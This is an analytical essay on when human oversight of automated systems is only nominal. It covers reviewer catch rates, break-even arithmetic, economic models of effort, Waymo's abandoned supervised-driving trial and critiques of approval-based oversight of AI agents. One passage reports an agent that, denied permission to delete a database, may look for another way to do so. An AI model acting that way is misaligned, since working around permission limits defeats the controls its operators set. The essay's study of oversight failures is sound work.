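# When nominal human oversight is worse than none, and when to remove it deliberately

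## What human overseers of automated systems do, and when their role is only nominal

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of human oversight of an automated system: at least one person supervises the system, typically with the authority to influence what it does or what follows from it. Police in most of Spain, for example, use a computer system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported her partner for violence is to be attacked again. It uses the answers to 35 questions to produce a risk rating, which helps to decide how closely the police protect her. A "medium" rating means a follow-up within 30 days, and a "high" one within a week. Officers may overrule the rating and are trained to do so when the evidence contradicts it, but they seldom do. A 2014 study found that they accepted it 95%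 of the time, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025). Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, in an article that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

Human oversight of an automated system is nominal when a human check exists on paper but seldom changes what the system does, even when the system is wrong. It is meaningful when the person checking has the information, competence, time and authority to detect and stop errors, and does so. Officers who usually approve a system's ratings may be weighing each one and finding it sound, or they may be signing whatever appears on the screen.

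### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect. The UK Home Office has a tool called IPIC that recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. A staff member accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the Home Office sets no targets for either answer, according to its account in a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a computer's command line. Their users are often in the loop too, because many agents stop to ask permission before a step that could do damage.

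A person *on the loop* watches the system and can intervene, but the system continues unless they do. If they fall asleep, it runs unsupervised, whereas the work stops when a person *in the loop* falls asleep.

Review can also come afterwards, when an auditor examines finished decisions, reverses some and has the system corrected. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, distinguish oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. Later review can handle far more decisions than case-by-case approval, but it may come too late for a person harmed by a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about supervision "over the loop", which takes place above the level of individual cases. It recommends combining the forms of oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval only above a certain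 value or for vulnerable people. It also calls approval of every action impossible by construction when an agent is working on a long task. Some products have nevertheless asked for something close to that. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, developers using its coding agent, Claude Code, face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day through permission requests.

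In cars, the human role changes as automation increases. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly while the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a particular area or kind of weather.

### How a real check becomes nominal

Oversight can become nominal without anyone intending it. For example, a caseworker who used to decide benefit claims herself might now check a program's decisions. In the first weeks she reads every file. The program is nearly always right, so she reads for days without finding a mistake, and her attention drifts. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for a rare signal vigilance, and its loss over time vigilance decline.

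She also begins to trust the program. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs well, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". In a related effect, approval fatigue, people who have answered many requests, nearly all of them harmless, stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this fatigue among users of AI agents, who have to judge an agent's steps while trying to get their own work done with it.

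The caseworker also sees the program's answer before she opens the file, so it acts as an anchor, a starting point that biases her later judgement towards it. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a judge who has seen a "high risk" score for a defendant selectively notices the facts that fit it. One remedy is to hide the answer until the reviewer has reached her own, but she then has to decide the case from scratch, and the office loses much of the labour saving it wanted.

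Overseers may also have too much output to review. In workshops that Faas and colleagues held with psychologists and computer scientists, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An agent's output is even harder to keep up with. Mitchell and colleagues observe that its reasoning, choice of tools and intermediate results appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

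If the caseworker finds something odd, she can still agree with the program in one click, and nobody will ask her about it. If she disagrees, she may have to write a report, and if the program turns out to have been right, she alone is responsible for the mistake. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers could formally override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, the data protection authority for European Union institutions, reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore makes it a design principle that overriding a system should not harm an employee's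 career, especially where the employer measures staff by throughput.

Finally, skills fade with disuse. After a few years of checking, the caseworker is out of practice at deciding claims, and a colleague hired last month never learned how. Both now have more reason to defer to the program, so they override it less and get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which software developers who supervise coding agents report growing distant from the code they have to review. By this stage, the procedure may work much as if the machine decided alone, even though a person formally decides. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for this.

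### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers knew much of this long before AI agents. The classic paper on it is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Designers automate a plant, she writes, partly because they regard its operators as unreliable and inefficient. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Operators must also do whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which they often have little support.

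One of those tasks is to take over by hand when the automatic control fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when the control fails. Something is probably also wrong with the plant at that point, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the state of a process. Bainbridge notes that on manually controlled plants, they might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds can't prepare this way.

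Bainbridge concludes from vigilance experiments published in 1950 that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

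Bainbridge's most serious irony would apply even to an operator who never tired. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for those decisions in the first place, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should reject one.

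She suggested keeping operators and having them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also suggested that automatic systems should fail in ways that operators would notice. The most successful systems, which least often need intervention, might need the greatest investment in training. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

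Only some of this applies to a police officer or a software developer. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Someone who must answer each request always has something to do, and the greater danger is that they start answering by reflex. The points about losing skill and about checking a decision-maker better than oneself also apply outside control rooms.

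### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge described how the role fails. Sterz and colleagues ask what has to be true of the person for it to succeed, taking the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions. (They say "effective" and treat "meaningful" as a synonym.)

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives none, and neither does an override that is available for a split second. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. Institutions can also create pseudo-options. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group. The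 EDPS notes that this group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. Reviewers lack it when they see a score but not its basis, when they lack expertise in the subject, or when an anchor has already drawn their attention away from contrary facts. Explanations from the system do not always provide it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

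*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. An exhausted overseer lacks it, and dull work can also take it away. If monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight is ineffective, however conscientious the person. On this account, inattention is often a fault in the design of the work.

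An overseer lacks *fitting intentions* when they do not want to do what the role requires. The cause may be malice, as when a racist overrides a university's admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. More often, presumably, the employer's demands conflict with the role. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. A discrepancy often led to a debt notice, which officials were formally responsible for reviewing. Staff in theory had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, according to the EDPS, but management wanted a high volume, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

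Oversight is ineffective if any one condition is missing. For example, a reviewer who has training but no authority is ineffective, as is one who has authority but only 15 seconds for a review. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A person who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, whatever their job description. Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, expecting the threshold to vary with the context.

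### What an approval rate leaves open

A high approval rate, such as the 95% from Spain, does not by itself show that oversight is nominal. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the errors and rejects about 29 sound outputs. The two reviewers differ in their catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that they stop, and in their false overrides, the rejections of correct outputs.

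In Spain, about 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm, according to interior ministry figures in The Star. Most women with those ratings reported no further harm, so a careful officer might well have let many of the ratings stand, though the figures exclude unreported violence. Nobody can calculate from the 95% figure how many mistaken ratings officers corrected. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers about how the police use the tool.

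Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers that many users approve them by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because users may reject a plan simply because they wanted something else, while a permission request concerns only whether a command is safe.

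Better evidence would show whether reviewers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports such a comparison for child-welfare call workers, who were more likely to override a risk score when the score on their screen was badly miscalculated. Researchers need an independent way to know which outputs were wrong. They can recalculate the outputs later, wait to see what happens, or plant an error and count how many reviewers stop it.

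## Worse than which alternative: three comparisons and the arithmetic

Suppose an office plants errors in a system's output and finds that its reviewers stop about one in seven. That is a poor result, but the reviewers still stop some errors that would otherwise have taken effect. They are worse than no reviewers only if their presence also does more harm than those errors would have done. They might reject outputs that were right, or spend hours that would have prevented more errors elsewhere. Managers might also rely on them and run the system on harder cases or with fewer safeguards than they otherwise would.

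### Removal, redesign and refusal

"No reviewers" can mean three things. An organisation could keep the same system and take the reviewer away (removal). It could rebuild the system to run without one, for instance by adding automated checks or limiting what the system can do (redesign). Or it could do without the automated system, so that people make the decisions themselves or nobody makes them (refusal).

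People who agree that a check is "worse than nothing" often have different alternatives in mind. In a test by Anthropic, people answering Claude Code's permission prompts stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Removing the prompts would stop none, yet developers start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses them. Anthropic argues for redesign, because an automated check stopped far more of the same commands. A critic who thinks no agent should be able to delete a company's database could cite the same 13.6% as a reason to refuse agents that power.

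The test directly supports only Anthropic's conclusion. The developer needs another argument, presumably that the time saved is worth the extra risk. The critic needs to show that the agent's work is not worth the danger that remains under the best available check.

Redesign can also leave people with part of the work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones. Even if this policy works better than having people review every case, removing human review entirely might not.

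### The break-even point

The arithmetic is simplest when the alternative is removing the reviewer. Let *e* be the system's error rate and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. The share of decisions that are wrong and get through is *e*(1 − *c*). This cannot exceed *e*, so if nothing else changes, a reviewer who only stops errors cannot do harm.

False assurance changes *e*. Because a reviewer is in place, the organisation may skip a round of testing or use the system on unfamiliar cases, and so accept a higher error rate, *e*′. Review then does net harm if

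*e*′(1 − *c*) > *e*, or equivalently *e*′ > *e* / (1 − *c*).

If an organisation makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, 200 wrong decisions take effect without a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors stops 27 of them, and about 173 get through. The 13.6% comes from a test, but the error rates are illustrative. If trust in the reviewer leads the organisation to accept an error rate of 2.5%, there are 250 wrong decisions and about 216 get through, more than the 200 without a reviewer. The break-even error rate, at which the same number get through with or without the reviewer, is about 2.3%, roughly 16% higher than the original 2%.

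As a proportion, the rise needed to reach break-even is *c*/(1 − *c*), whatever the original error rate. It grows steeply with the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Errors that get through, out of 200 | Break-even error rate | Rise from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 2.1% | 5% |
| 13.6% | 173 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 50% | 100 | 4% | 100% |
| 90% | 20 | 20% | 900% |

With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, the organisation would have to accept ten times as many errors before review did net harm. The danger comes from a weak check that people believe to be strong. Suppose managers want no more than 200 wrong decisions in 10,000 to take effect. If they believe their reviewer catches 90% of errors, they could reasonably accept an error rate of 20% before review. If the reviewer really catches 13.6%, about 1,730 wrong decisions get through.

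### Measuring false assurance

Researchers have measured some parts of false assurance better than others. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had scored on a maths test. For each block of predictions, participants chose to get estimates from an algorithm or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

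Being able to adjust the estimates made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. It also raised their confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their involvement made the predictions slightly less accurate, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The participants were amateurs with no information that the algorithm lacked, so experts might do better.

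A person's presence can also reassure the people affected by the decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. It cites a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. Patients might trust the hospital with reviewing doctors more, even if those doctors had no authority to change a plan. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" for a similar reason, that it implies a safety nobody has examined.

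None of this measures *e*′. Greater uptake means that more decisions go through the system, not necessarily that more of them are wrong. Whether it does harm depends on who would have made those decisions otherwise. If the system is better than the people it replaces, misplaced trust in the reviewer could even do some good. To measure *e*′, a researcher would have to compare what organisations accept with and without a reviewer: how much testing they do before release, which cases they hand to the system and which other safeguards they keep.

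Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) makes an older argument of this kind about guards at nuclear plants, giving three ways in which adding guards could reduce security. The extra guards may fail together with the rest, for example if one of them is a saboteur. Guards may shirk because they count on each other, or the organisation may overcompensate by taking more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments only prove the need to think carefully about numbers, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Likewise, showing that reviewers can create false assurance does not show that the effect is large enough to pass the break-even point.

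### False overrides, cost and severity

Even when review creates no false assurance, a reviewer can do harm by overruling the system when it is right. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, review adds (1 − *e*)*f* to the error rate. In the example, the reviewer stops 27 errors and sees 9,800 correct outputs. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 28 of those, or 0.3%, review creates more errors than it removes. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors stops 180, and could wrongly reject up to 1.8% of correct outputs before review did more harm than good.

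This assumes a false override is as bad as a missed error, which may not be true. Rejecting a safe command might waste a minute of a developer's time, while overturning a correct diagnosis might harm a patient.

Reviewers' time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should check a figure that software has read from a document. Checking is worthwhile only if the reduction in the probability of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the check. In the example, the weak reviewer stops one error in every 368 reviews. At five minutes per review, that is about 31 hours for each error stopped, compared with less than five hours for the reviewer who catches 90%. The weak reviewer might be worth having for large payments but not for small ones.

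The catch rate also counts all errors equally, which can be misleading. Suppose that 190 of the 200 errors cause a loss of 1 unit each and the other 10 cause a loss of 100 each, for a total of 1,190. A reviewer who stops only 38 minor errors has a catch rate of 19% but prevents just 3% of the loss. One who stops only five grave errors has a catch rate of 2.5% but prevents 42% of the loss. When errors differ in severity, *c* in the break-even formula should therefore be the share of the loss that the reviewer prevents.

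False assurance is harder to notice in this case. If a reviewer stops 13.6% of both kinds of error, just two extra grave errors per 10,000 decisions would make review do more harm than good. The overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.02%, which few organisations would detect.

There is some evidence that people miss large errors at least as often as small ones. Sele and Chugunova's participants adjusted 60% of the least accurate estimates and 64% of the others, and their adjustments to the least accurate ones were smaller. This may partly reflect the task, since a pupil who scores far from what their profile suggests is hard to spot from the profile. A dangerous command or an absurd benefit decision may be easier to recognise.

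### When effort depends on the machine

So far, the catch rate has been fixed. In several economic models, the person chooses how much effort to put in, and that choice depends on how good the machine is, so a less accurate machine can give better results.

The best known of these is *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), in which an employer has a worker and an AI look for a good project. With probability *E*, the AI finds out what every project is worth, and otherwise it finds out nothing. The worker finds out with a probability equal to his effort, and each extra bit of effort is harder for him than the last. His own favourite project is worth only a fraction α as much to the employer as the best one.

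If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so the better the AI is, the less he tries. Giving the worker the final say instead makes him try at least as hard, because he then gets his favourite option whenever he finds it.

With one simple cost function from the paper, the worker's effort when the AI decides is 1 − *E*, where *E* is the AI's success rate. The employer gets *E* + α(1 − *E*)² as a share of the best possible payoff. Suppose α is 0.8. Without an AI, the worker makes full effort and the employer gets 0.8. With an AI that succeeds 40% of the time, the worker's effort falls to 0.6 and the employer gets 0.69. The employer does better with an AI than without one only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

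Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that an employer might want. A "replacement" AI decides, and an "augmentation" AI advises a person who decides. The employer wants both to be as good as possible. An "unreliable" AI also decides, but the employer keeps it less accurate than it could be so that the person stays attentive. An "antagonistic" AI advises but is biased towards options that the person dislikes, which gives the person a reason to work harder and avoid them.

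The case for a worse AI depends on strong assumptions. The worker's effort has to respond sharply to the AI's quality, and his interests have to be fairly close to the employer's. The case also assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is and that a better one costs no more. In the numerical example, a worker with no AI always finds the answer, which makes refusing to use the AI look better than it should. In the basic model, the AI makes no recommendation when it fails, so its failures are obvious. Reviewers usually have the harder task of catching wrong answers that look right.

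The model in Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which he also tested on recruiters, does allow for such answers. A reviewer receives a machine's signal about a job candidate and can either follow it or make an effort to learn the truth. The reviewer always makes the effort when the signal is worthless and needs none when it is perfect, and so is right in both cases. In between, the reviewer sometimes follows a wrong signal, so joint accuracy falls and then rises as the machine improves. This assumes that effort always reveals the truth. If effort only improved the chance of finding it, Dell’Acqua notes, the curve would be J-shaped, so the best machines would give better results than the worst.

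Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, a better AI always improves joint performance if people judge it accurately. Performance can fall only when people overrate the AI and withdraw too much effort. The two models differ mainly in who benefits from the saved effort. Qi and Wang's worker spends it on other projects, whereas in Athey and colleagues' model it benefits only the worker. A caseworker who checks faster and clears a backlog is closer to Qi and Wang's model, but a driver supervising an automated car has no such use for the attention saved.

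Reviewers' beliefs also affect the break-even point. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that continues until it is no longer worth the time. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the error rate misses errors in about 0.85% of outputs, whatever the rate is. If it rises from 2% to 2.5%, the reviewer checks for longer and catches 66% of errors instead of 58%, so about 85 errors per 10,000 outputs get through either way.

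False assurance among managers doesn't necessarily let more errors through if the reviewers learn of the higher error rate and respond. But if a reviewer thinks the AI is three times as reliable as it really is, they let through three times as many errors, or all of them if they stop checking. Lijo also assumes that reviewers care about the later consequences of an error as if they would bear them themselves, which many have little reason to do.

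Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that motivating reviewers to check carefully becomes unaffordable as the machine improves if their pay depends only on the accuracy of the final results, because checking then rarely changes those results. Under the simplest schemes of this kind, halving the machine's error rate at least doubles the minimum pay in their bound. Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one caught, so that the reward for checking depends on how often the employer plants errors, however rare the real ones are. This works only if reviewers can't tell which errors are planted.

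Yin and colleagues build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm facing this problem may rationally limit its use of AI, rely on the AI alone, or prefer a less reliable system. Planted errors seem better than a less reliable system. Both give the reviewer something to find, but the employer can undo a planted error that the reviewer misses.

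The machine's error rate is also somebody's choice. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that decides how accurate to make an AI and users who decide how much effort to make. In this model, if users judge the AI correctly, it is best to hold them fully liable for any harm. If they overrate it, the manufacturer can profit from their mistake, and making the manufacturer share the liability can bring the AI's accuracy closer to the ideal. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that holding the operator of an AI liable can be desirable only if it makes the operator monitor the system. A nominal reviewer who takes the blame but cannot monitor the system does not meet that condition.

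### What the evidence has to supply

To judge whether a particular check is worse than its alternatives, one would need to know:

- **The system's error rate without a reviewer.** When errors are rare, this takes many audits. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, Lijo calculates, an auditor would need to check 352 outputs and find no errors.
- **The catch rate**, separately for grave and minor errors, and when errors are as rare as they are in practice. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks.
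- **The false-override rate**, and what a false override costs.
- **The amount of review needed.** The same paper cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.
- **What else changes when a reviewer is added or removed**, including the error rate that the organisation accepts, the cases it gives the system and its other safeguards.
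- **How the alternative performs.** For redesign, this means the same figures for the new system. For refusal, it means the errors people make when they decide unaided, and the value of any work that would no longer get done.

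## The case against nominal oversight: remove the person, or do not use the system

Few critics of nominal oversight have all of these figures. They argue mostly from experience or from reviews of research, and they disagree about the remedy. Some engineers at companies that build automated systems want to remove the person and make the system good enough to run alone. Some researchers who study government want public agencies to stop adopting systems whose main safeguard is a person who cannot do the job.

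### Google's abandoned highway system

In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent cars to employees from outside the team. The volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, settled into one lane and switched on the automated system, which they had to supervise constantly. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they would be on camera.

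They enjoyed it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after her commute. Chris Urmson, who led the project, recalled a Porsche owner who had called it "stupid" and then did not want to give the car back (Fortune, 2016). But people did not watch the road as they had promised. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone.

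John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, gave a more alarming account in October 2017, when he showed reporters videos of employees napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones in the cars at up to 56 mph (Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017). He called the findings "pretty scary" and said that the drivers had lost track of their surroundings, which made it hard to take over. At the Frankfurt motor show in 2019, he said that Google had called the product AutoPilot and had warned employees that it would take the system away if the cameras showed them breaking the rules (Matousek, *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*). Google ended the project after one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph.

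The accounts differ on dates. Waymo's spokeswoman dated the filmed tests to 2013, not 2012, though a trial that began in autumn could have run into the new year. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, told a US Senate committee that the highway work ran from 2011 to 2013 and that Google changed course in 2013. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette put the change in 2014, when Google announced a prototype designed to need no driver.

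They also differ on motives. Krafcik, who joined only in 2015, presented the sleeping driver as the turning point and said the decision followed within a couple of days. Urmson was there at the time, but neither his testimony nor the 2015 account mentions anyone falling asleep. Both give a motive besides safety, which was to serve people who cannot drive at all. Business Insider's *Here's the biggest thing Google got wrong about self-driving cars* cites Bloomberg reporting that Larry Page, chief executive of Google's parent company, kept pushing for full autonomy although staff told him it was holding back progress. Many of those staff left for projects more likely to reach the market. Google's leaders may therefore have been readier than most to treat the videos as decisive.

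The trial shows that signed promises, cameras and the threat of losing the car failed to keep everyone attentive, even among the company's own staff. Ordinary customers would presumably do no better. But the trial was not a controlled experiment, and none of these accounts gives the share of employees who misbehaved. It also doesn't show that the supervised cars were more dangerous than ordinary driving, which would require crash data.

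Inattention matters because taking over is slow. Waymo's 2015 account cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels about 500 metres in 17 seconds.

### The "false summit"

Krafcik concluded from the trial that the better a company makes its driver assistance, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Similarly, in Dell'Acqua's model, the joint accuracy of person and machine falls before it rises as the machine improves. A company that improves driver assistance step by step may have to pass through a period in which the system works well enough that drivers pay less attention, but still can't drive safely without them.

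Google tried to skip that period. Its new prototype had backup systems for braking, steering and computing, and its design left out the steering wheel and pedals. Urmson told the Senate that controls allowing a passenger to intervene might make a fully self-driving car less safe. After leaving to run Aurora, another driverless-car company, he still saw driver assistance and driverless cars as two distinct problems, according to Highways Magazine.

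Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* restated this view in August 2026. Its last lesson is that improving a driver-assistance system in the hope of reaching full autonomy is a "false summit". Part of the argument is that people who supervise a car may smooth over unusual situations without realising it, so its developers never learn how the car would have coped alone. If so, even an attentive supervisor makes it harder to find out how good the system is.

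Waymo has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends favor its long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route. Waymo's more than 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that its own approach can produce driverless cars, but little evidence about whether a rival could do so by improving driver assistance.

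Waymo also replaced the driver with other checks. A separate onboard AI system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that risk a collision. Another program, the "Critic", searches recordings and simulations for bad driving. People still judge whether each version is ready for the road, but they do so before deployment, when they have test results and don't need to react within seconds.

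### Brandwine's argument about approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, similarly argues that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions go from doing a good job to an okay one, and soon to a poor one. He told the technology site The Register in June 2026 that humans "are not terribly consistent", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He gives the example of an emergency-room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency.

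Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each of Amazon's agents has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it was acting for. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, the employee who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody asked them to approve the script. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and Amazon caps each agent's permissions and generates narrower ones for each task.

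The limits are necessary because an agent can fixate on a harmful method. One asked to upgrade a database may try to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission, it may look for another way to do so. Brandwine reports much better results from explaining to the agent why it must not do this. He also concedes that Amazon is weighing the risk of using untested software against the risk of falling behind.

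Under this arrangement, an employee can be responsible for actions they never saw. That seems fair if they chose to give the agent broad permissions and understood the danger, but less fair if they used the standard settings and the agent found a route no one had foreseen. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are responsible for failing to prevent a harm only if they had the power and knowledge to prevent it.

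Amazon, like Waymo, would gain if customers accepted the argument. Its products include an AI recruiter that interviews applicants by voice with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. But Amazon still uses human review itself. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that it introduced additional reviews by senior engineers after internal documents linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, which is mainly about repetition, because a senior engineer who examines one proposed change has a different job from a user who approves commands all day.

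### The premise often left out

Put together, the argument for removing the person runs roughly as follows:

1. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right do not stay attentive enough to catch its rare errors.
2. Instructions, training and surveillance do not change this enough.
3. Keeping such a person does harm, because others rely on the check or because it hides the system's weaknesses.
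4. Engineers can make the system good enough to run alone, and can establish that they have done so before they remove the person.

Krafcik and Brandwine mostly discuss people's failings. But those failings justify removing the person only if the system can run alone. If Google had simply taken the driver out of its 2012 cars, the cars would have met situations they could not handle, with nobody on board to help.

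Making the system good enough took Google and Waymo years. In March 2016, Urmson testified that test drivers were aboard every car. In 2019, backup drivers still sat behind the wheel during rides with Waymo's taxi service. The company therefore relied on human supervisors for at least six years after deciding that people could not be trusted to supervise its cars. Because those drivers were there to test the cars, they may have been more attentive than the commuters.

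How much the system must improve before its reviewer can be removed depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a system has an error rate *e* and its reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of decisions that are wrong and get through is *e*(1 − *c*). A redesigned system with no reviewer lets fewer errors through only if its own error rate is below that, so the redesign must eliminate more than a share *c* of the original errors. Removing a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors therefore requires cutting errors by more than 13.6%, while removing one who catches 90% requires cutting them more than tenfold.

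A redesigned system can therefore easily outperform one with a nominal check and still be unsafe. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1.7%, the redesigned system does slightly better than the old one with its weak reviewer, but 170 of every 10,000 decisions are still wrong. If those decisions send people to prison or take away their benefits, 170 may be far too many, with or without a reviewer. Someone who doubts that engineers can reduce that number has a reason to oppose using the system at all.

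### Green's two flaws

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the most developed case of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned controversial American risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare.

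Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven go further and require human involvement to be "meaningful".

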